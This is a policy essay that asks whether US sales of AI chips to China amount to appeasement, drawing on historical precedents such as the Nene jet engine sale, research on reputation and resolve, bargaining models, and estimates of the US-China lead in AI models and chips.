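Britain's treatment of the United States around 1900 is the best-known case of successful appeasement. Kennedy, in *A Time to Appease*, calls it exceptional and complains that very few American commentators on appeasement seem to know about it. In 1895 President Cleveland demanded that Britain accept arbitration in its dispute with Venezuela over the border of British Guiana, and hinted at war if it refused. Britain gave way. The arbitrators later awarded it most of the disputed land, so its real concession was to let Washington have a say. In 1901 Britain gave up its treaty right to an equal share in any canal across Central America. In 1903 the British judge on a tribunal over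 the Alaskan border sided with the Americans against Canada. The Royal Navy was soon withdrawing most of its ships from American waters. Britain and the United States never came close to war again, and in 1917 they fought on the same side.

According to its publisher, *Appeasement in International Politics* (Rock, 2000) argues that the success of appeasement depends on what kind of adversary a state faces, what it offers, and what other reasons the adversary has to accept. Rock compared five cases, from Britain's dealings with the United States to American dealings with North Korea in the early 1990s. He recommends different methods for different adversaries, ranging from concessions alone, through exchanges in which each side gives something, to concessions mixed with threats. In Britain's case all three conditions were favourable. The United States wanted to be the leading power in the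 Americas, which Britain could accept, and Americans had a profitable trade with Britain that a war would have ruined.

Britain also had more dangerous rivals elsewhere, above all Germany. Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, explains why that matters. He starts with a puzzle about a chain store that has branches in many towns and may face a new competitor in each town in turn. In any one town, the chain would lose less by sharing the market than by fighting a price war. But if competitors aren't sure how much a price war would cost the chain, it can gain by fighting the first one, because the rest may then stay away. Economists showed in 1982 how a reputation for fighting could be worth having, and the usual case against appeasement relies on the same logic.

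Treisman changes one assumption by supposing that fighting uses up resources. A state that resists an early challenger may then have too little left to resist the next one. The next challenger can see this, so a show of resolve may invite the attack it was meant to prevent, and a state may have to give way in one place to deter challengers in another. Treisman's example of success is imperial Britain, and his example of failure is Spain under Philip IV, which exhausted itself in the seventeenth century trying to protect its reputation.

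Selling chips to China is hard to fit into this argument. China is the main rival, not a lesser one that the United States could appease so as to concentrate on a greater threat, and refusing to sell would not use up American chips or soldiers. Treisman's logic might support a mutual limit on AI development if the greater threat is the technology itself, because companies racing less hard could put more computing power and researchers into keeping AI systems under control.

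Britain's success should also worry advocates of restraint. Britain got peace and eventually an ally, but it permanently gave up first place in the Americas and later lost it in the world. Americans might accept that outcome if they thought China would use first place as they have. Few of them think so, and a hawk can add that Britain was yielding to a democracy with a similar language and legal tradition. Still, the case shows that a rising state can accept a concession from a stronger one without continuing to demand more.

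### Jet engines for the Soviet Union

The closest precedent for selling chips comes from the start of the Cold War. In the spring of 1946 the Soviet Union asked to buy Rolls-Royce's Nene and Derwent jet engines and the right to manufacture them. Clement Attlee's Labour government was heavily in debt. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Comet Affair*, the Soviet order came with a warning that a refusal would harm relations and might deprive Britain of timber it needed. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, feared that the Soviets could be making copies within three to five years, and exclaimed at one meeting, "How mad we are!" The Air Ministry was not worried. Rolls-Royce was already working on far more powerful engines and was confident of staying several steps ahead.

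The government withheld the manufacturing rights but allowed the engines to be exported. According to Hansard (1948), the record of debates in Parliament, it let Rolls-Royce sell 10 Nene engines in September 1946 and another 15 in March 1947. Sales of 30 Derwent engines brought the total to 55. Britain banned further exports in March 1948. By July that year the Soviets had a prototype of a new fighter, the MiG-15, powered by a Nene, and by October 1949 they were producing an almost exact copy of the engine in quantity. British and American forces faced those fighters in Korea. Hansard (1953) records a junior minister in the next Conservative government telling the Commons that the sale had helped to cut Britain's lead in this type of engine from about five years to three or less.

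The minister had a party interest in making Labour look foolish. Labour's defenders said that the Nene was already obsolete and no longer secret, and that the Soviets could not learn how to make the engine by examining it. They also suggested that without it Soviet engineers might have developed captured German designs instead. But British experts who examined parts from captured MiGs found copies of the Nene, some improved to give more thrust, according to Hansard (1951). According to the RAF Museum's *Mikoyan-Gurevich MiG-15bis*, the fighter had no suitable engine until the Nene arrived.

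But the Soviets did not need British engines for long. On May Day 1954 they flew new bombers over Red Square, powered by a more advanced type of engine that they had developed without a Western one to copy. If Britain had refused in 1946, it would probably have delayed its rival by a few years, but it would not have kept its lead permanently. Those few years mattered because a war broke out during them. Hawks who think recursive self-improvement will soon decide the AI contest have the same reason to care about a short delay.

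The Nene sale closely resembles the H200 sales in several ways. The Soviets had designed a good aircraft and lacked one component, much as Buchanan and Pottinger say China has what it needs for AI except chips. In both cases the seller wanted the money and trusted its own engineers to stay ahead. Britain could also have tolerated the consequences of refusing, so the Nene is a better example than Munich for hawks who want to show that a firmer policy was available.

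The Nene sale is a weaker example of how selling a chip does harm. Twenty-five engines were enough because Soviet factories could make thousands more once engineers had studied a few. Taking apart an H200 would help China much less, because China lacks the machines to make such chips in large numbers. Each chip gives China only that chip's computing power, and China has to replace it when it becomes outdated. Limiting the number sold therefore does some good, though it would have been useless for the engines. Still, the three million chips that McGuire thought China might buy in a year would be an enormous transfer even if nobody copied one. Selling China the machines that make chips would be closer to selling the Nene, since China could use them for years to supply itself.

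The Nene sale also shows how a concession can strengthen a rival without emboldening it. The Conservative critics complained that it had given the Soviets a better fighter, not that it had encouraged Stalin to demand more.

### Comparing the cases

The table sets the three cases beside American policy towards China.

| Feature | Germany, 1935–39 | United States, 1895–1903 | Soviet Union, 1946–48 | China, 2025–26 |
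|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's aims | Conquest, as Prague made plain | First place in the Americas | Disputed in 1946, less so by 1948 | Disputed |
| What it received | A larger navy, a free hand in the Rhineland, then Czechoslovakia's defences and arms | A say in border disputes, and control of a future canal | 55 engines that it could copy | Permission to buy H200 chips up to a limit; under mutual limits or talks, no equipment |
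| Could the other side recover it? | Only by war | Not without a quarrel, and Britain never tried | No, once the Soviets had copies | Future sales can stop; delivered chips stay but become outdated |
| The conceding state's own arming | Rearming, but falling further behind | The largest navy in the world, with too many places to defend | About five years ahead in jet engines | Well ahead in chips; six or seven months ahead in AI models, on ChinaTalk's estimate |
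| Danger to both sides | A war, which Hitler was ready to risk | A war that neither wanted | None that the sale reduced | Nuclear war, and AI systems that escape human control |

China in 2026 has little in common with Germany in 1938 on these features. The United States is ahead of its rival, whereas Britain was behind, and it has handed over no territory. A hawk can reply that the comparison needs to match only in the feature that made appeasement fail, just as an engineer comparing two collapsed bridges would check whether they shared the joint that failed, even if one bridge was longer.

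That feature was the rival's aims. Munich failed because Hitler wanted more than Britain could offer him. If he had wanted only to bring the Sudeten Germans into Germany, the agreement might have kept the peace, even though it left Czechoslovakia helpless. Britain's dealings with the United States also support this, since the Americans gained a good deal and were then content. Czech weapons and factories made Hitler more dangerous when the policy failed, but didn't cause the failure.

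The reply is good, and it makes the hawks' task easier, because they only have to show that China is a revisionist state, not that Xi resembles Hitler or is planning a war. But the comparison with the 1930s can't help them show this, since Hitler's aims are no evidence of Xi's. It can only suggest what would follow if the hawks were right about China.

Even then, two differences in the table would matter. Record thinks Hitler was beyond deterrence, but a revisionist China that faces American nuclear weapons can probably be deterred, so it might take a concession, ask for another, and stop when the United States refused. The danger from AI itself could also give such a state a reason to keep some agreements, while Hitler had no comparable reason to keep his word about Czechoslovakia. A government that hoped to dominate others with AI would not want to lose control of its own systems, so it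 might honour a limit on recursive self-improvement as long as it believed in the danger and doubted that it could cheat undetected.

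## Checking whether concessions make a rival bolder

If China takes one concession and then asks for another, its leaders may have learned something from the first about American resolve, meaning how much the United States will risk or suffer to get its way. A Small Wars Journal (2026) review of a book about Taiwan defines a reputation for resolve as what others believe about a state's willingness to stand firm, based on its past behaviour. The claim that a concession on AI emboldens China means that the concession damages the American reputation for resolve in Beijing.

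### How a concession would embolden China

The July 2025 decision to let China buy Nvidia's H20 chip, for example, emboldens Chinese leaders only if they see it as a concession. They then have to conclude that Trump will tolerate less pain in a dispute than they had thought, and expect less resistance to something else they want, such as a better chip or fewer arms for Taiwan. Finally, they have to act on that expectation by making a demand or taking a risk that they would otherwise have avoided.

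Any step between the sale and bolder Chinese behavior can fail. Chinese leaders may see the sale as business rather than a concession. They may already have thought Trump irresolute, and so learn nothing new. They may decide that he cares little about middling chips but a great deal about Taiwan. Or they may expect him to give way again but keep quiet to avoid alarming Congress.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped American thinking about deterrence in the Cold War, believed that giving way in one place usually invited challenges in others. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo (2016) recall in *What American Credibility Myth?* that Schelling thought the Korean War was worth 30,000 American lives because of what it taught Soviet leaders to expect. In a 1965 Defense Department memo, protecting America's reputation made up 70 per cent of the case for staying in Vietnam. Scholars who later studied the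 records of past crises found surprisingly little evidence that rivals reasoned as Schelling supposed.

### Crises in which past retreats hardly counted

Mercer's *Reputation and international politics* (1996) used a series of crises before the First World War to test whether deterrence theory or social psychology better explained how reputations form. Psychologists had found that people tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to the other person's character and behaviour they like to circumstances. When a state backs down, its adversary is pleased, so it assumes that circumstances forced the retreat and might not do so next time. When the state stands firm, the adversary is displeased and decides that the state is stubborn by nature. On Mercer's theory, a state can therefore get a reputation for firmness among its adversaries but not one for weakness.

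*America's Reputation Isn't On The Line* (Appel, 2013) quotes Mercer's summary that leaders in these crises and around the Korean War worried about their reputations, but were often mistaken to do so. Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, for example, was certain in 1950 that his country's credibility was at stake in Korea. If Mercer is right, Chinese officials who were glad to get the H20 would have attributed the concession to Nvidia's lobbying or the needs of the moment, and would not have counted on another.

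Daryl Press tested the idea on different crises in his book *Calculating Credibility* (2005). He compared the theory that leaders judge a threat by the other side's record with his own theory that they judge it by the other side's present power and its interest in the matter. In *The Credibility of Power* (2004), an article on the 1930s, he argued that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured Britain and France and dismissed them once it had shifted towards Germany, and that a history of broken commitments did not affect their judgement.

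For his doctoral thesis of 2001, *What causes credibility?*, he searched American and British archives on three Cold War crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet American and British officials took its threats more seriously as the years went by. The same officials worried constantly about their own countries' reputations. The American Conservative's *The Politics of “Credibility”* suggests that one reason for this double standard is that leaders assume their opponents are more aggressive than themselves, whatever those opponents have done.

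Press's theory implies that chip sales would still make China bolder if the chips made it stronger, whatever the sales suggested about American resolve. A hawk who accepts the theory should therefore worry about what a concession gives China rather than whether it makes the United States look weak.

Hitler's own words are evidence for both sides. On 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland, he told his commanders that Britain and France would probably not intervene (Hitler 1939, *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief*). Many of his reasons concerned the military balance, as Press would expect. He thought that Britain could send at most three divisions to the Continent, had only 150 anti-aircraft guns, and wanted no war for two or three years. But he also said, "Our enemies are small fry. I saw them in Munich."

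In that remark, Hitler used a past concession to judge the men who made it, and one of them, Chamberlain, was still prime minister. *Reputation for Resolve* (Lupton 2021) focuses on the reputations of individual leaders rather than countries, and the speech suggests why that might be sensible. But the speech does not show that Munich caused the war. Hitler also told the commanders that Germany's advantages would be gone in two or three years, and that he feared only that somebody would propose mediation at the last moment. He might have respected a firmer Chamberlain and still gone to war.

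### A pattern across two centuries of disputes

In *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo examined which countries get challenged in the first place, because they thought sceptics had been wrong to focus on what leaders say during a crisis. They used a record of 2,332 militarised disputes between 1816 and 2001, ranging from threats of force to war. They counted a country as having a bad reputation if it had yielded without using force, and a good one if it had fought and won. Their main measure left out stalemates and compromises because onlookers could interpret those either way. A retreat counted in full the following year, and its weight then fell to zero over ten years.

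A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for a decade. This held after controlling for the relative strength of the challenger and the target, the distance between them, their alliances and forms of government, and how many disputes the target had recently been in. Countries that had fought and won faced fewer challenges. A change of leader made no clear difference, which counts against the view that reputations belong mainly to individuals.

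The effect was weaker when the past dispute was less like the new one. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out the rival to which a country had yielded, the increase in risk fell from more than 100 per cent to about 60 per cent. A country that had yielded over territory was more than fifteen times as likely to face a new territorial challenge. If the country had yielded over something else, the risk of a territorial challenge rose far less, and that rise could have been due to chance.

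These figures are correlations. A country that yields may have weaknesses that its rivals can see but that an index of national power doesn't measure. The data also include the number of challenges but not the size of the demands, so they can't show whether a rival asks for more each time. And there were 2,332 disputes worldwide in 186 years, or about a dozen a year, so twice the usual risk is still a small risk for most pairs of countries.

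A more important limitation for AI is that countries in this study got a bad reputation by yielding in a military dispute, whereas nobody threatened force to obtain the H20 or the H200. A mutual limit on AI development would be a compromise, and Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left out compromises because their lesson was unclear. Their results are a reason to take emboldenment seriously, but we cannot infer from them how much any concession on AI would embolden China.

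### Why the studies disagree

The scholars disagree partly because they studied different stages of a dispute. Before a crisis, a government has to guess how another will respond, and the other's past conduct is one of the few pieces of evidence it has. Once the crisis has begun, it can watch troops moving and read diplomatic messages, so past conduct matters less. Press studied leaders who already had this newer information, while Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo studied whether a crisis began at all.

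They use the Falklands to show the difference. Argentina's foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, had noticed that Britain negotiated over its colonies instead of fighting, from Suez in 1956 to Rhodesia, and in 1982 the junta was confident that Britain would not fight for the islands either. A historian who read only what Argentine leaders said after the invasion would find them discussing how little Britain valued the Falklands, and might conclude that Britain's past conduct had not influenced them. Argentina had drawn a wrong and dangerous lesson, because Britain did fight.

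The example also shows why power and interests are hard to separate from reputation. Press contrasts them with reputation, but a government often learns what another cares about by watching what it has fought for. This is Harvey and Mitton's main objection to Press and Mercer in *Fighting for Credibility* (2015). They add that Press and Mercer tested a crude theory that no serious deterrence theorist believes, in which everyone predicts a state's behavior from its conduct in its last crisis. They also doubt that a handful of crises among great powers, some more than a century old, can guide policy in a very different dispute. That doubt also applies to hawks who want to draw conclusions about chips from these crises.

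Newer research tends to support the view that reputations exist. *Redefining the Debate Over Reputation and Credibility in International Security* (2020), a review of several books, finds growing agreement that they matter, but no full explanation of how observers reach their conclusions. That gap is a serious problem for the appeasement objection, which depends on what Chinese leaders in particular conclude. Even if they draw the lesson hawks fear, protecting a reputation may not justify every sacrifice. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo doubted in 2016 that it could justify losses on the scale of the Korean War, partly because the United States no longer faced a rival like the Soviet Union. A hawk could fairly say that it does now, and refusing to sell chips would in any case require a far smaller sacrifice than fighting a war.

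### Rare earths, the truce and Taiwan

We can check the recent record to see whether American concessions on technology came before or after Chinese demands. China first restricted exports of several rare earths in April 2025, in response to Trump's new tariffs. He let Nvidia sell the H20 to China three months later, so that decision cannot have prompted the restrictions.

China's sweeping export controls of October 2025 came after the H20 decision and are the period's best candidate for a case where a concession made China bolder. Hawks can argue that China restricted exports, saw Washington relax a chip ban within months, and then restricted exports further. But in between, the United States had imposed restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China acted less than two weeks later, which suggests retaliation. The timing does not explain why China chose such a powerful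 measure, and its leaders may have been readier to use it because they expected Trump to back down.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October and suspended both sets of measures for a year. This time the American concession plainly followed Chinese pressure. It left the two governments roughly where they had been in August, since each gave up something it had only just imposed. In December Trump went further and offered China the H200 chip.

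No new round of rare-earth controls followed that offer. The Indian Express' *Trump-Xi bonhomie can’t paper over tensions* reports that in September 2026 the two governments extended the Busan truce beyond November, when China's suspension of the controls was also due to end. The new deadline is 10 January 2027. Rush Doshi said at the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* (2026) that the extension was shorter than expected. Chip controls were off the summit's agenda, so nothing visibly links the extension to a concession on technology.

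Pressure over Taiwan is even harder to connect with chips. At the same summit, Xi urged Trump to oppose Taiwanese independence, while the United States was holding back an arms package for the island worth about $14 billion, according to The Indian Express. Xi made the request after the H200 decision, but Beijing has opposed Taiwanese independence and American arms sales for decades, so the request is not a sign that it has become bolder.

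Holding back the arms was a concession in its own right, whatever the reason. If the pattern in Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's data carries over, the arms delay should worry hawks more than the chip sales do, because it concerns territory. It could also affect what Taiwan thinks of the United States. An article in Small Wars Journal distinguishes resolve from reliability, which is whether an ally believes that Washington is willing and able to protect its core interests. Mercer's psychological theory also suggests that the delay could hurt Taiwan's view of the United States, since Taiwan's leaders would be unhappy about it and so more likely than Chinese leaders to blame it on American character.

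In November 2026 the United States applied pressure first, with its rule on data centres, and China then threatened countermeasures and welcomed Trump in Shenzhen. China could have retaliated by restoring its rare-earth controls, or by letting the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States expire later that month. Officials in Beijing blamed the new curbs on divisions within the American administration, according to a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times as *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In it Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump Xi's best option because China needed to stop the spiral of export controls. If the officials did see the curbs that way, they were working out whom to talk to rather than how resolute the United States was.

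### Leverage that worked, or harm to both sides

Hawks' simple explanation for these events is that China found a weapon that worked. In *Washington's Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China's Growing Strength*, Burnham (December 2025) argued that the United States had given up a winning position because it was afraid of disrupting trade. He was concerned that China could now exert pressure without openly threatening anything, though he did not expect the H200 to make much difference to China's computing power.

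Doshi gave a similar account of Chinese aims in September 2026. In his view, Xi wanted to preserve the stability that followed the use of rare earths for the rest of Trump's term, and to use that time better than the Americans did until China had far more leverage. Chamberlain's defenders say that he made concessions to gain time. On Doshi's account, it is the rival who is trying to gain time, so one should expect China to stay quiet while it does so.

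The other explanation is that both governments drew back because each could hurt the other badly. The United States depends on China's minerals and China wants access to American customers, as The Indian Express points out, so neither has had much reason to force a resolution of their deeper disputes. In 2026 Trump also faced a war with Iran and an election, while Xi faced a slowing economy and had a Communist Party Congress to prepare for. On this view, Beijing learned that its leverage worked and that the United States had leverage too.

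The truce fits this second explanation better, because both sides gave something up. The H200 decision fits the hawks' explanation better, since the United States offered to sell China more than it could buy before the dispute and, in Burnham's words, got "little in return". But Trump made that offer when China was making no public threats, and his advisers and Nvidia had their own reasons for wanting the sales. Nobody outside the two governments can say how much the memory of October influenced him.

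Press would add that Beijing did not need the truce to learn that American factories depended on Chinese minerals, since anyone could see that in the trade figures. A hawk can answer that Beijing could not tell from those figures how much disruption an American president would tolerate, and that it found out in October. Both would agree that the United States should find other sources of rare earths, because China would then have less to threaten it with and what Beijing had learned about American weakness would no longer apply.

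### What would count as emboldenment

To show that a concession had emboldened China, we would need to see China make a new demand or take a risk it had previously avoided. Neither new American pressure nor a jump in Chinese power could be enough to explain the change. The change should be clearest in the field where Washington gave way. If, after the H200 offer, China had threatened to cut off rare earths unless it could also buy Blackwell chips or chipmaking tools, the hawks would have a strong case.

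Evidence of how Chinese leaders reasoned would strengthen the case that concessions embolden China. A Chinese negotiating brief that cited the H200 decision as grounds for asking for more would be the same kind of evidence that Hitler's remark about Munich provides for 1939. Such documents rarely become public in time to inform policy, so for now the best check is to compare how hard China presses after American concessions and after refusals. If it presses as hard after refusals, the concessions are not the cause.

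China's controls of October 2025 do not meet this standard because American restrictions came between the concessions and the controls, and no later Chinese act comes as close to meeting it. The claim that concessions emboldened China is therefore unproven but not refuted, since a China that was biding its time, as Doshi thinks, would have behaved much the same. The truce deadline of 10 January 2027 will also be a poor test. If China demands more to renew the truce, hawks will blame the concessions of 2025 and advocates of restraint will blame the data-centre rule of November 2026.

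## Checking whether a lost AI lead could be won back

A concession can do lasting harm even if Chinese leaders learn nothing from it about American resolve. It could let China catch up in AI, and the United States might be unable to regain its lead after learning that it had misjudged China's aims.

The political scientist Robert Powell modeled this problem from Britain's position in the 1930s in *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (1996). A declining state does not know whether a rising one has limited aims, which the declining state would rather satisfy than fight over, or unlimited ones. The sooner it stands firm, the stronger it will be if war comes, but the more likely it is to fight a war it could have avoided. In the model, it generally makes a series of concessions while it learns which kind of rival it faces. This makes sense only if the state can survive having made concessions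 to a rival with unlimited aims.

### Concessions that change the next bargain

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) studies bargaining over things that affect how strong each side will be later, chiefly territory. Many other things that governments bargain over, such as tariffs or fishing rights, leave both sides about as strong as they were. In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide a territory. In each round, one state proposes a division and the other accepts it or goes to war. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much land it held in the previous round, so a state that gives up land in one round is weaker in the next.

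Fearon found that as long as power shifts smoothly, the threatened state doesn't fight at once, even though its rival can't promise to stop making demands. The rival asks for a concession too small to be worth a war, gets it, and then asks for another. How far this goes depends on how much each concession increases the rival's chance of winning a war. If the increase is small, the conceding state grows more willing to fight as it loses more, and the demands stop at a stable balance. If the increase is large, the state that began weaker loses nearly everything without a war.

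If each extra batch of chips improves a country's models a little less than the one before, a concession would narrow the American lead without ending it, but if self-improving AI makes each batch more useful than the last, small differences would grow. In Fearon's model, however, a runaway process ruins the weaker side, and the United States is now the stronger, so it would have to concede enough to fall behind before the process turned against it. Fearon also mentions the common view that nuclear weapons favour the defender among great powers. If that is right, a shift in AI would change the odds of winning a war less.

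Power can shift suddenly. A state that gives up a mountain pass may lose most of its ability to defend itself at once. It may prefer to fight for the pass because the other side could not credibly promise to leave it alone afterwards, which is known as the commitment problem. In Fearon's model, any sudden jump in power could cause a war if both states cared enough about the future. Powell (2006) showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* that this result depends on treating the damage from war as a one-time loss. If war permanently destroys a share *d* of the prize, the chance of winning has to jump by more than *d*/(1 − *d*) to cause a war.

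Suppose the United States and China are disputing a prize worth 1, open conflict would destroy 0.2 of it, and each has an even chance of winning. Each can then expect 0.4 from a conflict, which is half of the remaining 0.8. Now suppose a concession raises China's chance of winning by 0.05, to 0.55. China could expect 0.44 from a later conflict, so it will not settle for less. The United States can still keep up to 0.56 by settling, which is more than the 0.4 it could expect from fighting now, so the two can make a deal.

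If the concession instead raises China's chance by 0.3, to 0.8, China will insist on at least 0.64. That leaves the United States with at most 0.36, less than it would get by fighting at once. China might promise to take a smaller share, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it was stronger. With these numbers, the United States does better by fighting at once if the shift is greater than 0.25, provided that both governments care nearly as much about the future as about the present.

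A concession below the line can still be unwise. Six concessions of 0.05 add up to 0.3, though each looks acceptable when it is made, which is how the slicing in Fearon's model works. The example also assumes that China would rather fight than leave things as they are, so Washington must choose between conceding and fighting. Trump did not face that choice over chips, so he had reason to refuse even a small concession if he was getting little in return.

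The threshold also rises with the cost of conflict. If conflict would destroy half the prize, the shift would have to exceed 1, which is impossible, and a nuclear war would destroy far more than half. These models therefore give little reason to expect a war between nuclear powers over a shift in AI, and more reason to worry that the side losing ground would gradually concede.

The same calculation helps to judge a mutual limit on AI. Either country might break the limit, so both need to know how far the odds would move before the other noticed and caught up. If inspectors would find a hidden project within weeks, cheating gains little and both sides can safely agree, but if a cheater could win a decisive lead first, the agreement would be unsafe whatever the two sides promised. A deal that kept China in second place would also require it to trust the United States not to exploit a permanent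 lead, which may be why Salib expects China to refuse any such deal.

### How months of lead could become permanent

A lead of a few months lasts only if the leader keeps advancing. Suppose that AI capability, however one measures it, doubles every four months in both countries. A six-month lead is then one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8, and a three-month lead is a factor of about 1.7. These ratios stay the same as long as both countries keep the same pace, but a follower six months behind will reach the leader's current level in six months.

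The factor of 2.8 is a ratio of whatever was measured, such as the length of the tasks a model can complete, so it does not mean that the leader has 2.8 times the wealth or military power. Even a large advantage might not help a navy that is short of ships, though a slight one might decide a contest between hackers.

Recursive self-improvement could make the lead grow. Suppose that once American systems pass a certain level, the American doubling time falls to two months while China's stays at four. After a year the United States would have gone through six doublings and China three, so the American lead would have grown from 2.8 times to about 23 times. At its own pace, China would need another 18 months to reach the level the United States had at the end of that year.

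But China would presumably pass the same level six months after the United States did, and then speed up too. The ratio would settle at 8, far more than 2.8, and would keep rising if doubling times kept shrinking, but China would still reach each American milestone six months late. The lead would become permanent only if something stopped China from following. China might have too few chips or be unable to find out how the American systems worked, or the United States might use its months of greatest advantage to block Chinese progress.

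Hawks who make the charge of appeasement fear that the United States would be left behind. But if China reached self-improving systems first, American companies would have far more chips to catch up with than Chinese companies have now. They would have a good chance of catching up unless China used its lead of some months to stop them. The claim that a lost lead is permanent therefore depends on what the leader would do with it, as well as on how fast AI can improve itself.

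Published results do not yet show runaway progress. The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions and tasks) into one index. Since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason step by step before answering, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, against 6 points a year for models that do not reason this way. The new technique sped up progress, but the pace has been constant since, even though American companies now use AI to help build their next models. These results do not include unreleased systems, so a company could be improving much faster than they show.

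A lead may also be useful because it lets the leader slow down. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes Amodei's argument that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead, so they need a large lead for "breathing room". If American companies were seven months ahead and worked at half speed for a year, they would lose six months of that lead, assuming China kept its pace. On this view, a government that gives up part of its lead has less time to make AI systems safe.

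Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and none of them had a clear answer. She points out that evaluations over the previous year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet Americans kept describing China as catching up or even winning. If no lead feels large enough, nobody will use it to slow down. Amodei's argument is a sound reason to refuse a concession if a government has already decided how much of its lead it would use for safety, but a weak one if it has no such plan.

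### How far ahead American models are

In July 2026 the American lead seemed to disappear in a day, when the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3. The model beat the best Anthropic and OpenAI models in the evaluator Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In Arena's broader ranking of text models, it finished ahead of the model that was Anthropic's flagship until June, and it cost 40 per cent less. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

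A week after the release, American and British government testers reported that Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, with 41 software flaws, it never took full control of its target, while the best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. These results were preliminary and came from a small number of tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain them. American companies restrict what their public models will do for hackers, so a company that trained on those models' answers would find little about hacking to copy.

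CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, had found a similar pattern in the spring with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. The model was about as good as American ones released two months before on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI (2026) found it comparable to the eight-month-old GPT-5 on CAISI's own tests. CAISI had committed to its set of tests before seeing the results, and some were unpublished, so no company could have trained its model on their answers. To combine the results, CAISI used a method that psychologists developed for exams, which estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability together.

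The size of the gap depends heavily on the measure used. DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent on a well-known set of hard science questions, only six points below OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, it scored 44 per cent, against 78 for GPT-5.5. On CAISI's overall scale, its odds of solving a given task were less than a tenth of GPT-5.5's. Someone could therefore choose among these results to argue either that China had caught up or that it was far behind.

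Percentage comparisons tend to show the smallest gaps, partly because models that get nearly everything right can't differ by much. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports one such comparison from Stanford University's AI Index. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports another, by Bloomberg Intelligence, in which DeepSeek scored 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese, so a small gap between the best models can also hide a larger one below them.

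By late November the reported gap had widened again. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* put the best Chinese model at 47 points and the best American one at 65 on an index from the company Artificial Analysis, though a recent change in the company's method had lowered Chinese scores. The article warned that the lag could grow to nine months.

| Source | Date | What it compares | China's lag |
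|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | The best models of each country on Epoch's index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Caixin Global, on Stanford's AI Index | April 2026 | The top models of each country | 2.7 per cent |
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five fields | About 8 months |
| The Business Times, on Bloomberg Intelligence | October 2026 | The top models of each country on LiveBench | 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year |
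| Tom's Hardware, citing Epoch AI | November 2026 | GLM 5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu, with Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |

Some much-quoted figures do not belong in this table because they compare open models with closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average, and in 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (the UK AISI) put the lag at four to seven months. These figures do not measure the gap between the countries, though writers often use them that way because most leading Chinese models are open. OpenAI has also released an open model, and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is closed. The nine-month prediction in Tom's Hardware has the same flaw, since it starts from Mozilla's estimate that open models were three to six months behind.

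Together, the measures in months suggest that China was between six and eight months behind for most of 2026. They also suggest that a lead in models is easy to lose and fairly easy to regain. Even if Kimi K3 matched the best American models on some tasks in July, American companies were able to build better ones by November because they still had the researchers and chips.

### How far ahead American chips are

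The American lead is much larger in chips. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and supports export controls, compared Huawei's and Nvidia's production in 2025 for ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. A Bloomberg report implied that Huawei was making about 300,000 AI chips that year, and the Commerce Department's figure was 200,000. Nvidia was making about five million, each five or six times as good. On those figures, Nvidia was producing roughly a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei. Some analysts believed that Huawei could make millions of chips, but even if it had made two million, Nvidia would have produced more than ten times as much computing power.

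McGuire expected the gap to grow. According to the companies' own plans, Nvidia's late-2027 chip will be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's chip of the same year. To match Nvidia's output, Huawei would then have to make about 200 million chips, which he thought impossible. His calculation assumes that both companies keep to their plans. It also assumes that they make only their best chips, which he admitted was probably wrong.

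These figures cover production, which differs from a country's stock of computing power. Nvidia sells chips all over the world, and Chinese companies use imported and smuggled chips as well as ones they rent abroad. McGuire said that well over half of the world's AI computing power was in the United States but gave no figure for China. The gap between what the two countries' companies can use must therefore be smaller than a hundred to one.

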